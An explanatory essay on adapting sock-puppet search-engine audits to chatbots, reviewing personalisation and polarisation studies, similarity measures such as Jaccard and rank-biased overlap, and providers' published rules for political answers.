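# Auditing chatbots with search engine methods: does the provider shape answers on contested social questions more than the user does?

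## How simulated users are used to audit search engines

A sock-puppet audit tests an online system from the outside. Researchers write programs that act as users, choose each simulated user's traits and queries, and compare the results. Since the early 2010s, they have run these audits mainly on search engines, to find out whether two people who type the same words see the same pages and, if not, why. In a large recent audit, *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*, Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of search engine had more effect on the amount of polarising material shown than the query's wording, its language or the user's location.

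People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, and researchers study chatbots with the same tools they used on search engines. A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, and the reader chooses among ten or so of them. A chatbot composes one answer, so the provider (the company whose search engine or chatbot gives the answer) also influences the wording. That influence could be considerable on contested social questions, which divide the public by values, such as abortion or transgender rights. But the user may also have more influence than with a search engine, because they can tell a chatbot who they are and what they think, and argue with its answers. One view is that the provider shapes the answers more than the user does, as with search engines. Another is that the user shapes them more. A third is that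 a method designed to compare lists of links can't settle the question for generated text.

Several layers shape a chatbot's answer, and the provider controls most of them. The core is a language model, which the provider trains on a very large body of text and then trains further to give the kind of answer the company prefers. The provider also places hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and may use them, for example, to keep the model neutral on political topics. Filters check the question, the answer or both, and can block or replace a reply. Many chatbots also run a web search and pass the pages they find to the model, in which case a search engine's ranking affects the answer too. Some have a memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into the current one. People who use the chat interface (the provider's website or app) get all these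 layers. Researchers more often use the API, which gives their programs access to the model, and may get the model without the layers added in the chat interface.

### Kinds of audit

The word "audit" here comes from research on discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers two résumés that match in education and experience, one from an "Emily" and one from a "Lakisha", and count the replies. A consistent gap in replies suggests that the name caused it.

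Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed to treat internet platforms the same way. Their opening example is SABRE, a reservation system run by American Airlines that listed the flights of many airlines. American's staff noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the sorting to put American's own flights first. The company's president, Robert Crandall, told the US Congress that this advantage was the reason the company had built the system. In 1984, regulators required reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria on request.

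Sandvig and colleagues call this kind of disclosure a code audit, one of five designs they compare. They expected it to be of little use for modern platforms. Publishing the code helps spammers, and reading the code of a large system does not reveal how the system behaves, because its behaviour also depends on the data. The discussion site Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. A second design, the noninvasive user audit, asks ordinary people what they saw or has them share their results. It does not disturb the platform, but the researcher has no control over who searched for what, and people's memories are unreliable.

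The other designs send requests to the platform and record the responses. In a scraping audit, a program makes repeated requests without pretending to be a user. For example, a journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix address after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. In a sock-puppet audit, the program impersonates a user whose traits the researcher chooses. In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer human testers replace the programs.

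Sock puppets are clearly better than scraping for studying influence. A scraper has no traits to vary, so it can show what a platform contains but reveals little about how the platform treats different people. Compared with recruited users, sock puppets are easier to create in large numbers, can differ in exactly one respect, and can stand in for people who would be reluctant to take part, such as those with HIV. But they are less realistic, feed false data to the platform, and usually break its terms of service. Sandvig and colleagues feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They preferred crowdsourcing and doubted that sock puppets would be workable in many important situations.

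That forecast looks too pessimistic. The literature review *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) used "sock puppet" as a code for classifying the methods of published audits, along with scraping and crowdsourcing. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, included sock puppets in a guide to technical methods for regulators. It listed API audits separately because an auditor who uses an API gets data through a channel the platform provides and never sees what users see.

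### How an audit controls the comparison

An audit starts with a fixed list of queries. A liberal and a conservative who want the same news may type different words, so comparing their result pages would mix the effect of the query with how the engine responds to each user. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) took 120 queries from Google's yearly list of popular searches and from a health website. In *The Matter of Chance*, Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021) used only four: "us elections" and the names of three candidates. The LGBTIQ+ audit also varies query polarity, with some queries that are neutral towards the group or person they concern ("gay rights") and others that are negative ("gay agenda").

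To compare the search engines themselves, an auditor has to prevent personalisation, meaning changes to an answer that depend on what the system knows about the user. Search engines recognise returning visitors by cookies, small files stored on the visitor's machine, and keep records for people who have accounts. Each simulated user therefore starts with no cookies or browsing history and does not log in to anything. The bots used by Urman and colleagues deleted history, cache, cookies and other stored data after every search. To measure personalisation, an auditor instead gives one simulated user a history that another lacks.

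Auditors also need to control where a query appears to come from, because search engines infer a user's location from the machine's IP address. Auditors often rent machines in data centres, whose addresses look different from those of private homes. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines from Amazon's data centre in Virginia, but nine of them received results for the United Kingdom, probably because of an error in a location database. Renting also limits the choice of locations. For *Googling the Big Lie* (2024), an audit of search results about the 2020 US election conspiracy, researchers wanted a conservative state and settled on Ohio because Amazon offered no regions in the more Republican states.

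Residential proxies avoid both problems. They route traffic through IP addresses that internet providers have assigned to households, so a simulated user in Munich looks like someone at home there. Rönnback and colleagues used them and also set every localisation option on each engine, such as Google's country version or Bing's region and language settings. If left alone, these settings could vary without the researcher's knowledge. In *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of search results on the Israel–Palestine conflict, the engines prioritised local results as soon as the bots' browser language matched their location.

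Auditors have all their simulated users send the same query at the same moment, because search engines update their indexes all the time. Hannák and colleagues compared the same account's results from one day to the next and found that the order, in particular, changed a good deal. If one simulated user searched on Monday and another on Tuesday, these changes would look like a difference between the users. *Googling the Big Lie* ran 360 agents at once, 40 for each engine in each of three locations.

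Simultaneous queries can still reach different data centres run by the same company, whose copies of the index differ slightly. Hannák and colleagues therefore sent all traffic for each engine to one fixed server address. They also searched through the normal web page rather than the engines' APIs, because earlier research had found that an API sometimes returns different results.

A search can also affect the one after it. When Hannák and colleagues used an address in Boston to search Google for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the second page included results for the chain's shop in Hawaii. To measure this carry-over, they ran two browsers. One searched for "test" and then for "touring", the other only for "touring". When the two searches were less than ten minutes apart, the browsers shared on average seven of ten results for "touring", because the first browser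 also got pages about Turing tests. After ten minutes the carry-over disappeared, so they waited eleven minutes between queries in all later experiments. They saw no carry-over on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

Search providers run A/B tests, in which they show some users altered results to see whether those users click more. Nobody outside the company can tell who is in such a test, but auditors can measure the resulting noise with twin agents. In an experiment on gender, Hannák and colleagues set up one male account, one with the gender "other" and two female ones. The two female accounts were twins with the same settings and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. The difference between answers given under identical conditions is called the noise floor. A gap between the male and female accounts counts as an effect of gender only to the extent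 that it exceeds this floor. The methods section of Rönnback and colleagues, by contrast, describes clean browsers and four separate regional hubs in each country, but no identical pairs.

Auditors repeat their queries to avoid mistaking one day's accident for a lasting pattern. Hannák and colleagues ran theirs every day for 30 days, and the LGBTIQ+ audit went through its whole list three times. Rotating the agents also helps. If some addresses always query Google and others always query Bing, a peculiarity of the addresses will look like a difference between the engines. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021) recommends moving every agent from engine to engine. This spreads the damage evenly across the engines when an agent fails. It also means each address sends fewer requests, which triggers fewer of the puzzles that websites use to stop bots.

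### Measuring how far two result pages differ

Once the pages are in, the auditor needs a number for how similar two of them are. The simplest is the Jaccard index, the number of results that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on at least one:

$$J(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

Suppose one user receives the results A B C D E and another B A C F G. They share three of the seven different results (A, B and C), so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0.

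The Jaccard index takes no account of order. That is a serious gap, since people mostly click on the first few results. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that share only some of their items and whose top positions matter most. The idea is to compare the top one result of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and to average these comparisons with weights that shrink on the way down. In the notation of Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, the agreement at depth *d* is the number of items that the two lists have in common down to that depth, divided by *d*, and

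$$\mathrm{RBO}(S,T,p)=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}A_d\,p^{d},\qquad A_d=\frac{|S_{:d}\cap T_{:d}|}{d}$$

The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. One can think of it as the chance that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next. The calculation below uses *p* = 0.9 for the two lists above.

| Depth | Shared so far | Agreement | Weight | Contribution |
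|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | 2/2 = 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 3/3 = 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| 5 | A, B, C | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.039 |

The contributions add up to about 0.27, out of a possible 0.41 for two identical lists of five. The remaining 0.59 of the weight belongs to positions below the fifth, which nobody has looked at. If the second user had received A B C F G, with the first two results in the same order as on the other page, the sum would have been about 0.37, but the Jaccard index would still have been 3/7.

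Researchers often fill in the missing part by assuming that the agreement at the last visible depth continues at every later depth. In the example, this adds 0.6 × 0.59, or about 0.35, and brings the score to 0.62. Comparing scores from two papers requires checking whether both extrapolated in this way and which *p* they used. Urman and colleagues reported scores for *p* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.8, and the lower value gives more weight to the first few search results. Others derive *p* from data on how often people click at each position.

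Both measures compare web addresses, so two different pages that make the same argument count as a difference. Hannák and colleagues said they had not studied whether a changed link meant changed information. To judge content, search auditors usually take a rating for each website from an outside source, such as a score for political leaning, and average the ratings across the page of results.

### What the audits found

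Hannák and colleagues first applied their controls to real people. In 2012 and 2013 they paid two dollars each to 300 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of these workers, 200 had Google accounts and 100 had Bing accounts. The workers' browsers ran 80 searches through a server the researchers controlled. Whenever a worker's query went out, two scripts logged in to fresh accounts and sent the same query at the same time. The difference between the two scripts' results measured the noise floor, and the difference between the worker's results and a script's measured noise and personalisation together.

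With the noise floor subtracted, 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results differed because of who was asking. The top positions changed less than the lower ones. The queries with the most personalisation included "gap" and "human rights" on Google and "tax cuts" and "abortion" on Bing. The Google figure may be too low, because the workers' queries had to travel over an unencrypted connection, for which Google disabled some kinds of personalisation.

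Then Hannák and colleagues created accounts to find out which traits changed the results. They varied login status, cookies, browser, operating system, location, and the gender and age in the user's profile. They also gave accounts search, click and browsing histories typical of particular ages, incomes, levels of education and ethnic groups. Only login status and location made a measurable difference. Results for accounts in different US states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing, or roughly one different result per page. In the most direct test of history, ten accounts each clicked on one assigned news site, such as foxnews.com, whenever it came up in 24 searches a day. After a month, the site ranked no higher for them than for an account that never clicked.

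These experiments had one control account each. Urman and colleagues doubted that one was enough, since noise may not affect all identical users equally. They set up 200 agents on 100 machines in Frankfurt, all with the same hardware, the same software and IP addresses from the same range, and divided them among six search engines (Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Baidu and Yandex). On 26 February 2020, a week before the Super Tuesday primaries, the agents sent the four election queries at the same time and collected at least the top 50 results. With about 16 identical agents for each combination of engine and browser, the researchers could compare about 120 pairs of identical users, whereas a single control account allows only one such comparison.

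Identical agents received different results on every engine. For "us elections", only Yahoo in Chrome returned the same top ten results to all its agents, though their order varied. The amount of noise also varied by query, and results for "donald trump" were generally less stable than those for "joe biden" or "bernie sanders". On DuckDuckGo, results were shuffled more in Chrome than in Firefox. An auditor therefore cannot measure the noise floor for one query and apply it to other queries or browsers.

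The differences between engines were even larger. Across all pairs of engines, both browsers and four versions of the measures, 115 of 120 similarity scores for "us elections" were below 0.35. On this evidence, the provider's effect in search is well above the noise, at least for a few American political queries on one day. Urman and colleagues note that a snapshot cannot show whether a pattern lasts.

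Their agents had no history, however, and those of Hannák and colleagues had at most a month of it. For *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022) ran 150 bots for more than three months, from 22 October 2020 to 8 February 2021. Each of 25 US cities had two Democratic bots, two Republican bots and two without a party. Each day, a partisan bot visited three to five sites from its own set of ten partisan websites and ran three to nine partisan searches, always clicking on the first result. None of the bots logged in to an account, but Google could recognise each one by its unique combination of browser and device characteristics. Every day, all 150 entered the same election-related queries.

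The average Jaccard index between two bots was 0.58, which corresponds to about six shared results on pages of eight. This is much lower than the 0.91 reported by Hannák and colleagues, even though Matter and colleagues compared only the websites' domains, which tends to make pages look more alike. The figure is not a measure of personalisation, because it compares users who differ in both city and history and includes any chance variation on the day.

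To isolate the effect of history, Matter and colleagues estimated how a bot's earlier visits to websites affected the number of those sites on its first result page. More visits led to more familiar sites, but the partisan histories did not tilt the results politically. The sites that gained were mostly large and fairly centrist, while the fringe sites that gave a bot its party identity hardly ever reached the first page. Bots in Democratic cities, however, saw more liberal pages than bots in Republican cities, whatever their own party, and most of that gap came from local news sites.

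One careful audit found no effect of browsing history on Google, and another did. The results may differ because the later bots had more time and behaved more like people, and because Google had had eight years to change its system. Matter and colleagues add that the election was unusually well suited to the test. If only one website covers a topic, the engine has no alternatives to rank, and personalisation will not show even where it exists. Comparing the two designs cannot establish which of these reasons matters most, but it does suggest caution about null results. Hannák and colleagues urged the same caution about their own, since an audit can establish that a trait has an effect but cannot rule out effects on queries or traits that nobody tried.

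### Whether simulated users stand in for real ones

Simulated users are useful only if the search engine treats them as it would treat people, so auditors first check whether it has detected that they are programs. In the audit by Urman and colleagues, Yandex's bot detection blocked so many agents that only 6 of 16 in Firefox and 13 of 16 in Chrome completed the "us elections" query. Hannák and colleagues gave each invented account a name and a photograph, read the welcome messages in its inbox, and, as far as they could tell, lost no accounts. Matter and colleagues confirmed with security-testing tools that every bot's device and connection looked as intended, and with an independent location service that each bot appeared to be in its assigned city.

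Matter and colleagues based their bots' habits on data from real people, because a bot can pass as human without behaving like any actual person. They drew the partisan websites from links in more than 140 million tweets about the 2018 midterm elections. For search terms, they started with phrases typical of one party in congressional speeches and tweets, then kept those that, according to Google's records, people had searched for on at least 50 days and in at least ten states. As a check, they compared states and found that people used the Republican terms relatively more often where Republicans won more of the vote, with a correlation of 0.49. That correlation is high enough to show that the terms reflect political leaning, but real partisans must also search for much that the terms don't cover.

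The most direct check is to run real users and clean ones side by side, as Hannák and colleagues did with their paid workers. Google returned shops near the workers' homes even though all their traffic went through the researchers' server and seemed to come from a single place. Google must have had the workers' locations from another source, most likely their accounts. The tests with invented accounts had missed this effect because a newly created account has no such record, and a month of automated clicking did not create one.

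Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, compared search results in people's own browsers. In the weeks after Donald Trump's first inauguration, 187 participants installed an extension that ran up to 105 political queries simultaneously in a normal window and an incognito window, where Chrome withholds the user's existing cookies. They defined personalisation as one minus the rank-biased overlap of the two results pages. They judged it relatively low, and found it 19.3% higher for participants logged in to Google than for those who were not.

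This is the best support for audits with clean browsers, but both windows used the same internet connection, so comparing them could not detect adjustments to the user's location. Each participant also had only one incognito window, so there was no second one to show how much of the difference was noise.

A smaller study, *You can't see what you can't see* (Lai and Luczak-Roesch, 2019), found a wider gap. Thirty New Zealand officials each ran two work-related Google searches on their own computers while a clean virtual machine ran the same searches. The rank-biased overlap between the two sets of results ranged from about 0.4 to almost 0.8, depending on the weight given to the top results. With two self-chosen queries per person and no second clean machine for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from personalisation.

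Rönnback and colleagues left personalisation out of their audit, partly to compare engines on equal terms and partly because several earlier studies had found its effects to be small. Leaving it out seems a fair approximation for users who are not logged in. For logged-in users, the figures of Hannák and colleagues, now more than a decade old, imply that one or two results in ten differ from those a clean browser receives.

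## The case that the provider matters most

The argument starts from search audits, where the choice of engine usually changed the results more than a user's browsing history did. A search company decides which pages to index and how to rank them, so on this view it has decided most of what people will see before they type anything. A chatbot's provider also controls much of the wording of the answers, and can change its decisions for all users at once.

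### The LGBTIQ+ audit

The strongest evidence from search is the audit by Rönnback and colleagues. From 19 April to 11 June 2024, their programs queried Google, Bing, Yandex (the largest Russian engine) and Mojeek, a small British engine that deliberately favours lesser-known, less authoritative sites. All four run their own search technology, whereas many smaller engines pass on results from Google or Bing.

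A local specialist on LGBTIQ+ rights guided the writing of the queries in each language. The specialists worked independently, so the French list is not a translation of the German one. The full set had 3,766 queries for eight European countries. The programs ran three rounds in four regions of each country and saved the first ten results for every query, more than 1.5 million results in all.

The analysis covers 561,317 of these results, from four cities each in the United Kingdom, Germany and France. It excludes the other five countries because the researchers used ratings from the company NewsGuard to judge websites, and NewsGuard does not rate sites in those countries' languages. That left 1,297 queries. Some were about topics, such as the neutral "gender dysphoria" and the negative "gender nazis". Others named people with anti-LGBTIQ+ views, including a group that the Southern Poverty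 Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, lists as extremists.

NewsGuard gives each of about 12,000 web domains a credibility score from 0 to 100, based on nine criteria such as whether the site often publishes deceptive headlines. It considers sites that score below 60 untrustworthy. It also labels sites as left-leaning, right-leaning or without a political orientation, and flags those that have published disinformation or promote conspiracy theories. Rönnback and colleagues gave every page the rating of its domain, so any article on foxnews.com counts as right-leaning, regardless of its content. They left out platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, where the domain does not indicate what kind of content a page has.

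The engines fell into two pairs. The table shows the average number of results per first page from sites that score below 60, and the share of results from sites flagged for disinformation when the query was about a topic.

| Engine | Low-credibility results per page | Disinformation sites, neutral queries | Disinformation sites, negative queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 0.1 | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
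| Google | 0.3 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Yandex | 1.9 | 2% | 14% |
| Mojeek | 2.9 | 3% | 9% |

The search engines divided the same way on political leaning. At least three quarters of the results on Google and Bing came from sites without a political orientation, and the rest leaned left more often than right. Yandex and Mojeek returned more partisan sites, and for queries about topics, nearly twice as many leaned right as left. Most of their right-leaning results came from low-credibility sites (72% on Mojeek and 63% on Yandex).

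Differences between the three countries were small. In each, the great majority of results came from sites above NewsGuard's threshold, and most came from sites with no political orientation. The British results were the most politicised. Only slightly more than half of the British results for queries about people came from politically neutral sites.

Query polarity means something different when the query names a person. "Chaya Raichik is homophobic" is negative towards Raichik, one of the anti-LGBTIQ+ figures on the list, but the person who types it probably supports LGBTIQ+ rights. "Chaya Raichik is right" counts as neutral, although it sides with Raichik. As expected, the effect of polarity reversed for these queries. On all four engines, negative queries about people returned more left-leaning results, and neutral ones returned somewhat more conspiracy and disinformation sites. Rönnback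 and colleagues analysed queries about people separately from the others, because averaging over both would have hidden much of the effect of wording.

To find the queries that exposed users to the most polarising material, they combined leaning and credibility in a polarisation score. For a query *q* on one engine, let $p_q$ be the average leaning of the results, where a left-leaning site counts as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a right-leaning one as 1. Let $c_q$ be their average credibility. The score is

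$$P(q)=p_q\left(1-\frac{c_q}{100}\right)$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and moves further from zero as the results become more one-sided and less credible. If all the results for a query lean right, the score is 0.10 when their average credibility is 90 and 0.65 when it is 35. The highest score in the audit was 0.65, for "surgically mutilate trans confused kids" on Mojeek. On Yandex, "lgbt lobby" scored 0.42. Bing's highest score was 0.13, and no query on Google scored above zero.

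Left-wing and right-wing sites cancel out in the formula, so a page with five unreliable sites from each side scores zero, although its reader sees only polarising material. This flaw has little effect on the main result, which is based on counts of low-credibility and partisan sites.

### Whether the figures support the claim

Rönnback and colleagues conclude that the choice of engine affects exposure far more than the query, the language or the location. The usual way to support such a ranking is to calculate how much of the variation in the results each factor accounts for, known as its variance share. Neither the main text nor the appendices give variance shares. They instead compare averages, mostly for one factor at a time.

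The effect of the search engine depends on the query, which weakens the case that the provider matters most. Moving from Google to Yandex raises the share of results from disinformation sites by about 2 percentage points for neutral topic queries and almost 13 points for negative ones. Switching from neutral to negative queries on Yandex raises it by 12 points, about as much as changing engines does for negative queries. On this measure, wording matters a great deal on Yandex and hardly at all on Bing. A defender of the provider view can reasonably reply that whether wording matters still depends on the engine, but that is different from claiming that wording has a minor effect.

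The averages per page also need care, because only 38% of the results, and only 21% of Mojeek's, came from a domain that NewsGuard covers. According to the counts in the appendix, 28.8% of Mojeek's scored results fell below 60, which gives the figure of 2.9 per page of ten. That figure assumes that unrated sites are unreliable as often as rated ones. Counting only the sites with a known low score, as a share of all results, gives about 0.6 per page for Mojeek, 0.7 for Yandex and less than 0.1 for Google and Bing. This reverses the order of Mojeek and Yandex, but both still return at least seven times as many such results as Google or Bing.

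Rönnback and colleagues think their method underestimates the problem, because NewsGuard mainly rates sites with large audiences and polarising content is more likely to come from obscure ones. In their data, unrated sites did tend to rank lower on an index of how many other sites link to them. But a small advice centre's website can be obscure too, and nobody has checked what the unrated sites in this sample contain.

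Several of Rönnback and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. For topic queries, they give Google's share of results from disinformation sites as 1.6% overall, but 0.1% for neutral queries and 1.4% for negative ones. An average can't be higher than both of its parts. They also write that when Mojeek and Yandex users switch from neutral to negative queries, the number of polarising results (both low in credibility and politically slanted) rises from about 13 to 16 in every 100. That range might fit Yandex, which averages 15 in 100, but not Mojeek, which averages 26. They report a roughly eightfold increase for someone who moves from Bing to Mojeek, but their averages of 0.1 and 2.6 per page imply a 26-fold increase. The numbers of queries in the three languages add up to 1,318 in the text and 1,338 in the appendix, not 1,297.

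None of these mismatches changes which engines return the most unreliable sites. The shift from 13 to 16 matters most because the claim that polarity has only a minor effect rests mainly on it, and the disinformation shares for the same kind of query suggest a much larger effect.

The small effect of country is also hard to interpret. Users in each country searched in the local language and from their own list, so comparing Germany with France changes the place, language and queries together, and their effects could partly cancel out. According to the appendix, the English list has 201 negative topic queries and 93 neutral ones, while the German and French lists are close to even. On Yandex, the programs used the same .com site in all three countries.

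The large effect of the engine depends on which engines the researchers chose, and it would nearly disappear if they had compared only Google and Bing. In Europe, Bing and Yandex each have about 4% of the market and Google has most of the rest. The audit therefore mainly shows how much switching engines could change what people see, though few people switch. Rönnback and colleagues limit their conclusions to LGBTIQ+ topics and people, and say that other sensitive issues would need their own audits.

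### Search audits on other subjects

Three other audits suggest that large differences between engines are not limited to LGBTIQ+ queries. In *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19* (2020), Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa had 200 simulated users search for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese on 26 February 2020. They used the same six engines as the audit of the US primaries and compared about 50 results per user. On every measure, any two engines were less than 25% similar, except DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, which shared almost half their results. Google and DuckDuckGo had almost no results in common.

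Different links can still give the same advice, so Makhortykh and colleagues also compared the kinds of sources each search engine returned, sorting its 20 most frequent English results into categories. Health organisations made up almost half of Bing's results but less than a quarter of Google's, Yandex's and Yahoo's. Google favoured government sites, such as those of city councils, and Yandex's top results included a site called coronavirusleaks.com. At the start of an epidemic, these differences could plausibly affect what a reader believes, though nobody assessed whether the pages were accurate.

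Identical users of the same engine saw results that differed more for "coronavirus" than for an established topic such as the US elections. On Google and Bing, these differences mostly affected results below the top ten, while DuckDuckGo and Yandex also shuffled the top ten.

Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, used simulated users in California, Ohio and London to search five engines for "flat earth", "new world order", "qanon", "9/11", "illuminati" and "george soros" in March and May 2021. Two people read all 375 different pages that appeared among the first results and recorded whether each one promoted a conspiracy theory, debunked it, mentioned it without taking a side or did not mention it. Reading the pages avoids judging an article by its domain, but the sample was much smaller.

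Google returned no pages that promoted a conspiracy theory, except a few for "new world order" in the two American locations in May. Yandex returned the highest share of such pages, and Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo fell in between. Those three had similar results, probably because Yahoo and DuckDuckGo get some of theirs from Bing. Auditors who count them as three independent providers will therefore overstate their evidence.

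Results varied greatly by query but little by location or date. On Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, between a quarter and a half of the results for "flat earth" and "illuminati" promoted the theory, compared with less than 20% for "new world order". Most engines returned few such pages for "9/11", but on Yahoo the share came close to 50% in some rounds. The audit supports the view that the provider matters more than location, but it doesn't settle whether the provider matters more than the query.

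*Algorithmically Curated Lies*, by Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, comes closer to testing the claim that the provider matters most, because it estimated the effects of several factors together. In June 2022 its simulated users in Germany, France and Switzerland searched Google, Bing and Yandex for "ukraine biolabs" in English, German, Ukrainian and Russian. The query refers to a false story, spread by the Russian government, about American weapons laboratories in Ukraine. On Google, 33% of the results mentioned or promoted the story without debunking it, compared with 44% on Bing and 70% on Yandex.

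A regression compared results that promoted the story with results that debunked it. The odds of getting a promoting result were 42% lower on Google than on Bing. The text gives Yandex's odds as "3.0% higher" than Bing's, but given the shares above, this is probably an error for 3.0 times as high. The odds were 3.05 times as high for Russian queries as for English ones, and 64% lower for Ukrainian queries than for English ones. If the corrected Yandex figure is right, the largest gap between engines is about fivefold, compared with more than eightfold between languages. Searching from Germany instead of Switzerland raised the odds by only 11%.

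In this case, the language a user chose mattered at least as much as the provider. When the query was in German, 10% of Google's results promoted the story, compared with 64% when it was in Russian. Kuznetsova and colleagues attribute this to the engines' tendency to favor large news outlets. Large German-language outlets mostly debunked the story, but many large Russian-language outlets are under state control, so the same ranking rule can have opposite effects in the two languages. This was one query about one propaganda campaign, so it does not overturn the LGBTIQ+ audit, but it is evidence against the claim that the engine always matters most.

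### Rules for a chatbot's political answers

Urman and colleagues attribute the near-absence of conspiracy pages in Google's results to a deliberate effort by Google. Google's instructions to the people who rate its search results explicitly cover conspiracy theories and include an example about 9/11. Chatbot companies go further and publish general rules for how their models should answer, including on political questions.

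OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. It ranks instructions by authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come second, and only OpenAI can set or change them. Instructions from developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) come third, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which the model may set aside when the context suggests it.

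The rule in OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to contested social questions is "Assume an objective point of view". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version by the blogger thezvi, lists it at the user level, which means it is a default that users can change, but only by asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity should not change with hints about what the user wants to hear. If the model followed this rule perfectly, someone who merely sounds conservative would get the same answer about abortion as someone who sounds liberal, but someone who asked outright for the best case against abortion would get it.

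OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and has said that personalisation in its own products should not override any rule above the guideline level. It encourages but does not require outside developers to respect the same principles. Users typically cannot see system messages, so they have to take OpenAI's promise on trust.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It describes the values and conduct the company wants from the model and explains how Claude should weigh the wishes of Anthropic, the businesses that use its API and the people in the conversation. In its summary, Anthropic adds that it may give Claude further guidelines on specific issues, which should take precedence over general helpfulness but never conflict with the constitution.

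Anthropic had already trained Claude for political neutrality. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, the company wants Claude to make no political claims without proof and to avoid seeming either conservative or liberal. Anthropic uses system prompts and training that rewards answers it considers neutral, such as those that acknowledge the importance of traditional values. Roytburg (2025) notes in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that Anthropic publicised this neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke" AI. If political pressure contributed to the decision, it affected millions of users through one company's choice.

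Providers can also revise their rules at any time. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI changed the Model Spec's guidance on handling false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Many of the negative queries in the LGBTIQ+ audit contain such a premise, for example "gays spread corona virus". A search engine can return both pages that accept the claim and pages that reject it, but a chatbot has to handle the claim in its own answer. Changing one sentence in the rules can change how it does this in every such conversation.

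A provider can edit a system prompt and affect all users of its chat interface within minutes, but new behaviour that the model has to learn takes further training. OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour up to about three months ahead, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it. Training may teach something the company did not intend, and no training process covers every situation. The rules are therefore good evidence of what a provider is trying to do, but only testing the answers can show how far it has succeeded.

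An audit that compares providers detects only differences between them. If every company trained its model to give the same balanced summary on abortion, the share of variance attributed to the provider would be close to zero, even though the companies had decided everything about the answer. Something like this may be happening. In Anthropic's late 2025 test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, The Decoder reports. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and Anthropic was grading its own models alongside a competitor's. The test also measured balance, so models with similar scores could still differ in which facts they include.

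A model that adapts to its user's politics does so because of how a company trained it, so one could count even the user's influence as the provider's doing. But taken that far, the provider view could never be wrong. It is testable only as the claim that changing the chatbot alters the answer more than changing the user does.

### Evidence that chatbots differ by provider

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), is an early and influential statement of the provider view. A version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, with prompts as plain as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They avoided political questionnaires, which models often answer inconsistently. In a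 new conversation, the same model then read each description and rated on a five-point scale how positively its writer probably viewed the person.

Buyl and colleagues labelled the figures with 61 tags for political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings by tag. These averages differed mainly along a dimension from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of their variation. That percentage is not the provider's share of the variation, because both the model and the language affect where an answer falls on the dimension.

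The models' ratings tended to reflect the region where the models were developed. Western models gave relatively high ratings to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and Russian models to figures favourable to Russia. The gap was widest when each model was prompted in the language of its own region. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more highly than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

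Providers in the same country also differed. This is the study's most useful evidence for the provider view because the comparison holds language constant. In English, Google's Gemini was more positive than xAI's Grok about figures with progressive values, while Grok was more positive about those who stressed national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Few people would have predicted that grouping from the companies' public reputations, which is a reason to be careful with the word "ideology" in the study's title.

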